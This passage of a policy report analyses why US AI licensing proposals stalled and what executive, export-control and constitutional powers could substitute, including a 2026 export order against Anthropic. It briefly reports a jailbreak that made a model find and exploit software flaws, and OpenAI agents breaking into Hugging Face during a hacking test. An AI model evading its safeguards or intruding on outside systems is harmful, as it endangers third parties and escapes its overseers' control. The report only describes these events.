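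Chemical Facility Security News agreed in its *Review* (2025) that the bill would not let the department regulate developers. But it called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties, and expected it to grow into active regulation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after September 29, 2025, when the senators introduced it and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

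| | Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deciding body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department runs the tests |
| Developer's duty before release | Pass an evaluation and get a license | Run the official test and give notice | Take part in the testing program |
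| Can officials stop an unsafe model? | Yes, by refusing a license | Yes, by prohibiting release | Not on safety grounds alone |
| Maximum or minimum penalty | None given | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |
| New money | None given | $50 million | None |
| Last recorded action | Sent to Schumer's group | Introduced | Referred to committee |

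### What stood in the way

Schumer's group said it held the forums partly because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee." The forums brought the subject together for a few months, but in their roadmap the senators divided it among the committees again. Hawley and Blumenthal ran into the same problem. They had built their case for licensing in a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate sent their 2025 bill to the Commerce Committee, so a different chair decided whether it got a hearing. Romney's bill had also gone to Commerce.

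Cost was a smaller obstacle than staffing. The $50 million in Romney's bill was less than 0.2% of the yearly sum that Schumer's group wanted for AI innovation, though the bill only authorized the money and Congress would have had to provide it in a separate spending law. The bill would have let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and required eight agencies to lend it at least one employee each, which suggests that the sponsors doubted it could recruit enough experts through normal hiring. The Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test the world's most advanced models, to a standard matching skilled attackers, with no new funds, the kind of shortage Blumenthal had warned about in 2023.

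Some members, including Hawley, also distrusted new regulators. Of the two later bills, one put its office inside the Commerce Department and the other used the Energy Department, so even the senators most worried about frontier AI had stopped asking for the new, independent agency that Altman, Graham and Blumenthal had discussed.

Existing agencies made it harder to win the case for a new one. In April 2023 the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and two other agencies announced that they would enforce existing law against companies using AI. Existing law covers fraud and discrimination well enough, but it does not cover a model that could help someone build a weapon but has not yet hurt anyone. The Romney group cited testimony from September 2023 that the government might lack the powers to respond to such a model.

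Finally, licensing had to compete with AI problems that were easier to explain and address. The roadmap discussed fake intimate images, election deepfakes, copyright, privacy, jobs, immigration, health care and space debris. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to post intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, became law in May 2025. LegisLetter's *AI regulation* calls it the first federal law of the AI era. The act required no new agency, and Congress did not have to predict what future models might do.

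### The case against an agency

Three critics argued against Altman's plan, but they did not all object to the same part of it. Wheeler, the former communications regulator, opposed the license but wanted the agency. In his Brookings essay he called a license an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment." His commission oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and he had watched license holders use their economic power to gain political power and weaken the public duties attached to their licenses. Open-source developers and startups made a related charge of regulatory capture. Wheeler also expected "pirate AI," run without a license. His staff had shut down an unlicensed radio station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thought freely available models would be just as easy to run without permission.

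Wheeler still called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supported safety standards and an expert agency to enforce them. He wanted standards for a product's effects that would apply to everyone, like the limits on radio interference that the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet. This example is closer to licensing than he acknowledged, since a toy that must be certified before sale needs a kind of permission. His point about pirates is strong for small models but weaker for frontier models whose weights are not public, because training one takes a huge data center.

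The libertarian magazine Reason objected to the agency itself. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had "regulated the nuclear power industry to near death" and that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient. It said an AI agency on those models would deny people the technology's benefits "while providing precious little extra safety." The drug figure includes years of research and clinical trials, so it overstates the delay caused by government review. Romney's bill also had a 90-day limit on reviews, which none of the 2023 plans for licensing models had, but a rejected developer could have needed another 90 days for a second review, and half a year is a long time in this industry. Reason has a stronger argument that delay does harm, and no one had shown that an agency's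 tests would catch the dangers that mattered.

Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, thought existing agencies and laws were enough. In *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, the group also warned that licensing would raise costs, help China catch up and amount to "a backhanded attempt to license speech." It asked whether officials would give a license to GIPPR, a chatbot from a conservative search engine. Romney's bill addressed this concern well by barring officials from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had no such limit, so a hostile official might have had more freedom to refuse a license for political reasons.

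Supporters of a new agency replied that frontier models did not fit the way existing agencies divided responsibility. The Romney group made this argument for its fourth option, a new agency, and Wheeler agreed that laws written for the industrial age often fell short. The argument supports making someone responsible for frontier models, but an office in an existing department could do that work, and the Romney group eventually settled on that arrangement.

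### Did licensing do worse than other AI bills?

Most bills fail, so the failure of licensing may need less explaining than it seems. *From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, uses data from Congress's website to sort 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 by subject and by how far each one got.

| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
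| Expired | 14 |
| Waiting on a chamber's calendar | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. The researchers report that 4.23% of AI bills reached a final outcome (passed or declined by Congress), compared with 6.25% of all bills. The first figure does not match their own counts, since four bills out of 150 is 2.7%, and the outcomes add up to only 146. They are probably still right that few AI bills pass. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which used AI models to forecast legislation, worked from a similar American enactment rate of 14 bills in 558, or 2.5%.

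The collection is also far from complete. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 150 AI-related bills from the 2023–2024 Congress alone, so Khan and colleagues must have either used a much narrower definition of an AI bill or missed many bills.

They then used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a bill changes its odds of stalling. The features included the bill's subject, its chamber, its sponsor's party, whether it had bipartisan support, and its number of sponsors. No subject made a statistically significant difference. The category closest to licensing, advanced AI, had a coefficient of −0.77, which points toward less stalling, but with a p-value of 0.33, chance could easily produce a result that large.

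Only the number of sponsors stood out, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). The researchers suggest that broad coalitions lead to more debate. This result is shaky. They say they corrected for testing many features at once, but if 0.027 is the uncorrected p-value, it would not be significant after the correction. And if "stalling" means never reaching a final outcome, only four bills in the data did not stall. Two bills also go against the pattern. The Take It Down Act became law with 21 cosponsors, while the Risk Evaluation Act, which had one at its introduction, stalled.

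The data are of little use for answering the question about licensing because they have no licensing category and exclude most of the main proposals. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Romney group's April 2024 plan were never bills, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act a month after the data end. The data do include the Romney group's bill, but it expired two weeks after it was introduced.

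If each AI bill has roughly a 2% chance of passing, as three in 150 implies, then five separate licensing bills would have about a 90% chance of producing no law. Low odds alone could therefore explain why no licensing statute passed, but not why so few licensing bills were introduced. In the 16 months after the framework, its two sponsors never introduced one, even though the Senate majority leader had made AI a priority.

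## Could a president require licenses without Congress?

Without waiting for Congress, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. The order required frontier developers to report on their largest models. It did not require anyone to get permission, and the law behind it probably could not have supported such a requirement. Other laws do let the government license some of what AI companies do, mainly exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these laws against Anthropic, and two models went offline for 18 days.

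### The reporting rule of 2023

The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model," roughly a general-purpose model powerful enough to threaten national security. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report on their training runs, on who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In this report's terms, the order required registration plus confidential test results. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose this information for future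 models.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president steer private industry for national defense. The order did not specify which part of the act it relied on, but the Institute for Law & AI concludes from the order's wording and later statements by the Commerce Department that it was mainly section 705. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to enforce or administer the act.

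Officials can use section 705 to demand reports, take testimony and inspect a company's records, but not to forbid the release of a model. A company that answers fully has complied, even if its answers show that its model is dangerous. To turn the reporting rule into a license, the government would have needed another source of authority to prohibit releases.

Even the reporting rule in Biden's order stretched section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis." In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had complained that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would "intrude inappropriately" into people's lives. Some critics of Biden's order argued that the act was about production, not restriction.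 The Institute for Law & AI thought that argument was legally weak, and no court ruled on it before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The rest of the Defense Production Act

Title I of the act comes closer to a power to prohibit. It lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The Institute for Law & AI describes how a government might use these powers to build a partial licensing system. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order developers that did not to prioritize other work over frontier models.

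Such a scheme could cover training, which needs huge numbers of chips, but it would be a poor way to stop the release of a finished model. It would also go well beyond past practice. Administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials relied mainly on the priority power to get more masks and ventilators made. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to bar exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval, but it did so to keep scarce supplies in the country rather than to restrict a dangerous product. To uphold a licensing scheme, a court would have to accept that a law for increasing production also allows the government to restrict it.

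The act's other tools depend on a company's consent. Under Title III, the government can offer loans, purchases and subsidies with safety conditions attached, but a developer can turn the money down. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president approves. AI developers could use it to agree on safety standards or on a pace for larger training runs. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a possible "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime," though a developer that disliked the terms could stay out.

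When the Trump administration considered a review system for frontier models in spring 2026, Ball and Frazier (2026) reexamined the act in *Kicking the Tires* and found no clear basis for compelling a company to submit a model. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* is more hopeful, listing the act among the tools a president could use on AI, along with grants, contracts and emergency powers. That is reasonable for AI policy in general, but it doesn't establish the missing power to forbid a release.

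Most of the act is also temporary. Its main powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them that November and then extended them to September 30, 2026. In August 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in a draft stopgap spending bill, alongside other extensions that ran to December 11. The stopgap became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act was still in use in October, when the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III.

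The act's main powers therefore probably expire on December 11 unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a House bill would extend them for five years. Section 708 is permanent, but a licensing system that relied on section 705 or the allocation power could lapse whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president declare an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad and then regulate or prohibit dealings in which foreigners have an interest. It expressly allows the president to act through "licenses." The Treasury Department uses the act to run sanctions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. A president could plausibly use the act to stop American developers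 from serving customers in a hostile country, or to require a license first.

The act is much less useful for regulating a model that an American company wants to release to Americans. A government lawyer could argue that the large developers all have foreign investors or customers, but Ball and Frazier think courts would be unlikely to accept such a stretched reading. Congress also barred presidents from using the act to control "informational materials." In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The exception could plausibly cover an AI model that answers questions in text, too.

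In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The act allows a president to "regulate" imports, but the majority said that word does not include a power to tax, and noted that no earlier president had claimed such a power under the act. The decision does not affect ordinary sanctions licenses, since the act mentions licenses but not tariffs. But it suggests the Court might also reject an attempt to use the act for something new and very large, such as a licensing system for the domestic AI industry.

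### The January 2025 rule on model weights

Export control is a better fit because it works by requiring licenses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies may not send to some or all countries without a license. The rules define exports broadly, so showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States or posting private data on the internet can count. The rules generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain freely, which leaves out most open-weight models.

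In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a license to send those weights to most of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States or certain close allies. The rule also limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy.

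The rule did require licenses for frontier models, but only for moving their weights. An American developer could still have trained a dangerous model and released it at home without government approval. The developer could also have sold access to users abroad, because people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. The rule would have helped keep models away from foreign rivals, but it did not require any check of their safety.

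Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation," in a statement quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Since the rule never took full effect, no court decided whether export law applies to model weights. Most lawyers who have written about the rule think its coverage of model weights was legally sound.

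### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both were versions of one underlying model. Fable was on sale to the public with safeguards, while a limited group had access to Mythos, which had some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

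The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used it to make Fable find software flaws and write code that exploited them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours."

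Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It said applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for particular exports. Commerce often uses these letters to stop shipments of chips to China. This one cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach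 military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground was far too narrow to support the order. It concerns military-intelligence users tied to a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including a Canadian using the model for office work.

The first ground has a more basic problem, because it is doubtful that using a model over the internet exports anything. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

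The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers from Anthropic's model, so access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that people can also reverse engineer the finished form of ordinary software, yet the export rules don't treat showing that form to a foreigner as a release of technology.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. The rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that explains how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be a controlled export. That would justify a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thought the order was legally strongest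 if it covered only the weights. But such an order would not have affected customers, and it might have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers who could fix the flaw.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Three days later, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. Legion then dropped its suit, so no judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

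Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, objects that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

The June letter formally created a license requirement. From that evening, Anthropic would have broken the law by giving a foreigner access to either of two named models without permission. But both models were already on sale, and the requirement applied to them only because officials had chosen to act. For the industry as a whole, it worked as a power to block access, and the export rules would not have let Commerce test a model before its release to Americans.

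Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could go further by replacing private letters with a published control on all models above some technical threshold. A developer that could not separate foreign users from American ones would then need a license for almost any public release. This is the most realistic way for a president to get something like general licensing from existing law. It would still fail for a company that learned to check its users' nationality, and for open-weight models once their developers had published them.

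### Government contracts

A president has the most freedom over what the government buys. Agencies can refuse to use a model that has not passed certain tests, and no developer has a right to a federal contract. Such a requirement could influence every company that wants government work, but it cannot make it unlawful to release a model to the public. Courts have also limited how far presidents can regulate through contracts. Several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use purchasing law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated.

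The Trump administration tested those limits in early 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. On February 27 and March 3, it labeled the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Because the ban on contractors covered work unrelated to the military, it put pressure on private purchasing as well as limiting what the government bought. Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later described the government's record for these actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

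### How courts would read an old law

A company that challenged a presidential licensing system would probably begin with the major questions doctrine. This doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Licensing the largest AI developers would almost certainly count as such a power. The challenge would be stronger because Congress had considered AI licensing for three years without enacting it, although courts differ on how much weight to give failed bills.

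The doctrine is less certain where national security is involved. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the dissenters argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. A president who described AI licensing as an export control would be trying to use the dissenters' argument.

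In June 2024, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, so Commerce could no longer win by showing that "export" might reasonably include answering a foreigner's question. Courts may still give weight to an agency's view, especially a long-standing one, but Commerce's long-standing view, given in the three advisory opinions, is the opposite.

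The Supreme Court also said in *Loper Bright* that Congress can give an agency discretion, and the 2018 act gives Commerce a good deal of it over emerging technologies. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge agencies, so a challenger may have to show that Commerce went entirely beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. That is harder than showing that it made a poor decision.

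In practice, a president may not need to win in court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but obeyed it within hours, since breaking export law can be a crime. The dispute ended a week after Legion sued. An administration that keeps its orders short-lived and settles before a ruling can control a company's releases with a legal theory that might not survive in court. A permanent licensing system would be hard to run that way, because some company would eventually have enough at stake to litigate until a court ruled.

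### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s. The government classed encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an export license to publish his code. He sued in 1995. A district judge agreed that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the license requirement was an unlawful restraint on publication. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and offered no proper court review.

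Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the larger group of judges never decided it. Courts have often avoided the question since. When a lawyer named Christopher Stagg challenged the licensing of technical information about arms, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) found that he did not need a license for what he planned to do and dismissed the case as moot.

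The argument also fits some AI models better than others. Bernstein wrote his code for other people to read, and the panel limited its ruling to source code. Model weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read, so the government would argue that they are more like a machine than an essay. Courts have also upheld rules aimed at what code does, even when the code counts as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

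A model's answers look much more like speech, and users have some right to receive them. A license that depended on a model's ability to help build a biological weapon would be easier to defend than one that depended on its opinions or its power to persuade. Altman suggested persuasion as one of the tests in 2023.

Congress could remove most of the other legal doubts by passing a clear statute, but the First Amendment would apply to that statute too. The Ninth Circuit panel's complaints suggest that a careful licensing law would need narrow grounds for refusal, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge.

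## Why did open-source developers and startups oppose licensing?

Licensing also had opponents inside the AI industry. Developers who publish their models argued that licensing could not work for models anyone can copy, and startup investors argued that it would protect the largest companies from competition. Both groups made their case to the senators who were considering AI policy in 2023.

### Who answers for a published model?

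A license works only if someone can comply with its conditions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, add safeguards and switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control, because anyone can copy them, run them on private hardware and train them further. That further training can remove the safeguards for a small fraction of the original training cost. If a regulator later objects to an altered version, the original developer can't recall it, and the person who altered it may be anonymous or abroad.

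A licensing law could forbid developers to publish the weights of covered models, which would end open release at the frontier. Or it could allow publication but hold the original developer responsible for what other people do to the model, a risk few developers would take. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could make them (quoted in Willison, 2024).

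Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, had already made a longer case against licensing in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because no test can prove that nobody will misuse it. A regulator that demanded such proof would have to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff would still have the full model, and so would anyone who stole it or could spend about $100 million training another. Howard thought this imbalance of power would be more dangerous than open access. He wanted the law to regulate uses instead, with liability for people who cause harm and advance safety checks for some AI systems connected to sensitive infrastructure.

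Howard's argument works against a regulator that demands perfect safety, but no licensing system does. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies airliners even though some crash. An AI regulator could remove a model's safeguards and test whether it gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If the model doesn't, the developer could publish the weights without being responsible for every later change. The Romney group's April 2024 framework took roughly this approach with its tiers of license. The open-source objection is therefore strongest for models that would fail such a test, which are the ones licensing is meant to stop.

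Howard also claimed that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity," because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, during a test of their hacking skills. Howard could reply that testing a model with access to other computers counts as using it, but a law on uses would then have to cover what companies do with models before release, which is much of what supporters of licensing wanted.

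In December 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, compared AI models to electric motors in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, which he gave to the Senate. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons lab, so he argued that the government should regulate weapons, not motors. He accepted stricter transparency rules for companies that reach 100 million users, the same threshold Gary Marcus had used in May when he asked for safety reviews.

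Ng also put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century at only 1 in 10 million. He multiplied three guesses: 1 in 1,000 that a leading system goes rogue, 1 in 100 that other systems fail to stop it, and 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone. He called the calculation an illustration. The result is very sensitive to the guesses, and would be 1 in 10,000 if each were ten times higher.

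Other defenders of open models disagreed with Ng and Howard's view that the government should regulate only uses. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, told senators that a "restrictive licensing regime" would make a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. But in *Written Submission*, Surman (2023) also told them to be skeptical of anyone who wanted to regulate only applications, since some faults, such as bias and false answers, begin in the model. He wanted binding rules, with liability shared among everyone who builds or adapts a system.

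### The cost of a license

The economic objection starts from the fact that some compliance costs are the same for every company. The table uses invented figures for two developers that each spend $5 million a year on lawyers, tests and paperwork for a license.

| Illustration (assumed figures) | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Annual cost of a license | $5 million | $5 million |
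| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Same share if the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million | 0.05% | 0% |

The license takes 500 times as large a share of the small company's revenue unless that company is exempt, in which case it pays nothing. The objection is weaker for a startup that wants to train a frontier model, because training already requires a great deal of money. If training costs $100 million, Howard's 2023 figure, the license would add 5%. Delay could hurt such a startup more than the fees, since a company with one product and no other income can't easily wait months for a decision.

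Some opponents said the companies asking for licenses wanted these effects. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said big AI companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which a competitor would need "fleets of lawyers," Fortune (2023) reported in July. He compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere campaigners made the moral case for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture" in a post copied in the online forum thread *Regulate Us!* Ng told senators that companies facing open-source competition had a reason to exaggerate AI's dangers.

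Incumbents had reason to fear competition from small developers. In a Brookings essay, Tom Wheeler quotes a leaked internal Google email warning that "We have no moat," because one person with a good laptop could now do work that had once taken a major research organization.

The fact that large AI companies could benefit from licensing does not prove that they planned to use it to shut out rivals. Google had as much to gain from a barrier to entry as anyone, but it opposed a central AI regulator in June 2023. IBM also opposed one. OpenAI asked Congress to exempt smaller projects, which suggests it was not trying to keep small rivals out, although a threshold would still burden the few startups that came close to catching up. The critics of licensing had their own interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Meta had built its AI strategy on giving models away.

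The regulatory capture argument is more convincing as a prediction about what would happen once licensing began. Howard expected people who wanted power to seek jobs at the licensing body, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. Wheeler had seen something similar happen with broadcast licenses. Capture would be a danger even if everyone who asked for licensing in 2023 was sincere.

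### The open letter and the Senate forums

The best-known statement of the open-source position, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, came out at the end of October 2023, in the week of President Biden's executive order. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. It has 1,821 signatures, including those of Ng, LeCun and staff from Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. People with no obvious financial stake also signed, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

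The statement does not mention licensing. Its signatories acknowledged that open models carry risks and that they disagreed about how developers should release them. Some could have supported licenses for a few extremely capable models, so the statement is better evidence of support for openness than of opposition to Altman's plan.

These groups had good access to Congress. The head of Hugging Face testified at a House hearing in June 2023, where the committee's chair asked for help from "the open source community," according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. Mark Zuckerberg addressed the first of Schumer's forums that September and agreed that Congress should "support innovation and safeguards," according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). The Senate AI Insight Forum's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* include those of Andreessen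 and of Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a statement to the December 6 forum on AI risk with a section headed "Prohibition of Open Source AI." In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) said that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit licensing at the expense of startups. He also told the senators, incorrectly, that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. The error was important because he used the claim to argue that outsiders could check open models for flaws as they check ordinary open-source code.

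Schumer told the same forum that competition among open-source developers "could be a powerful tool" for safety if leading developers changed how they built their models (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). Three months later, Senator Todd Young, one of the four senators running the forums, discussed AI policy with Casado on stage at Andreessen Horowitz's conference (Casado, 2024, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*). The Senate roadmap came out two months after that and did not include licensing.

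The timing is suggestive, but the other side had similar access. The Senate AI Insight Forum's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* also includes submissions to the December forum from senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The opponents of licensing got a hearing, but nothing in these records shows that they changed a senator's mind.

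### How supporters of licensing replied

Supporters responded to the economic objection by proposing computing thresholds. A startup that adapts someone else's model uses far less computing power than the original developer, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover it. Some critics worry that a regulator could lower the threshold later. Congress could address that concern by setting the threshold in the statute, but it would then become outdated.

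Thresholds do little for open-weight developers, because a company that trains a large model for publication may well be over the limit. Supporters of licensing pointed out that publication is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix or withdraw the model for everyone, but once the weights are published, it can only release a new version and hope that people switch. The comparison with open-source software is weak for the same reason. Programmers can find and repair bugs by reading ordinary code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and a malicious user has no reason to install a safer version.

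The companies that defend open weights now accept part of this. In July 2026, 25 companies and other organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

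Self-interest also does not explain all of the support for licensing. Marcus did not run a frontier lab, and the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Policy are nonprofits that wanted stricter rules than most companies did. Some opponents were disinterested too, including the academic economists who used Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* to urge governments to promote open models. Since both sides included people with no money at stake, licensing has to be judged by what it would do.

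### The Commerce Department's report of July 2024

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. During the study, Mozilla (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, and others urged "great caution" about regulating the publication of models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued its report on July 30, 2024.

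In the report, NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time." In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited this advice to "currently available systems."

This was a conditional victory for open-source developers. The officials based their advice on a lack of evidence, not on a finding that open weights were safe. They wrote that measuring the added risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult," and that their report offered "relatively little insight" into future models, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Under the recommendation's own terms, officials would need to reconsider it once open models became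 much more capable.

### Stronger open models in 2026

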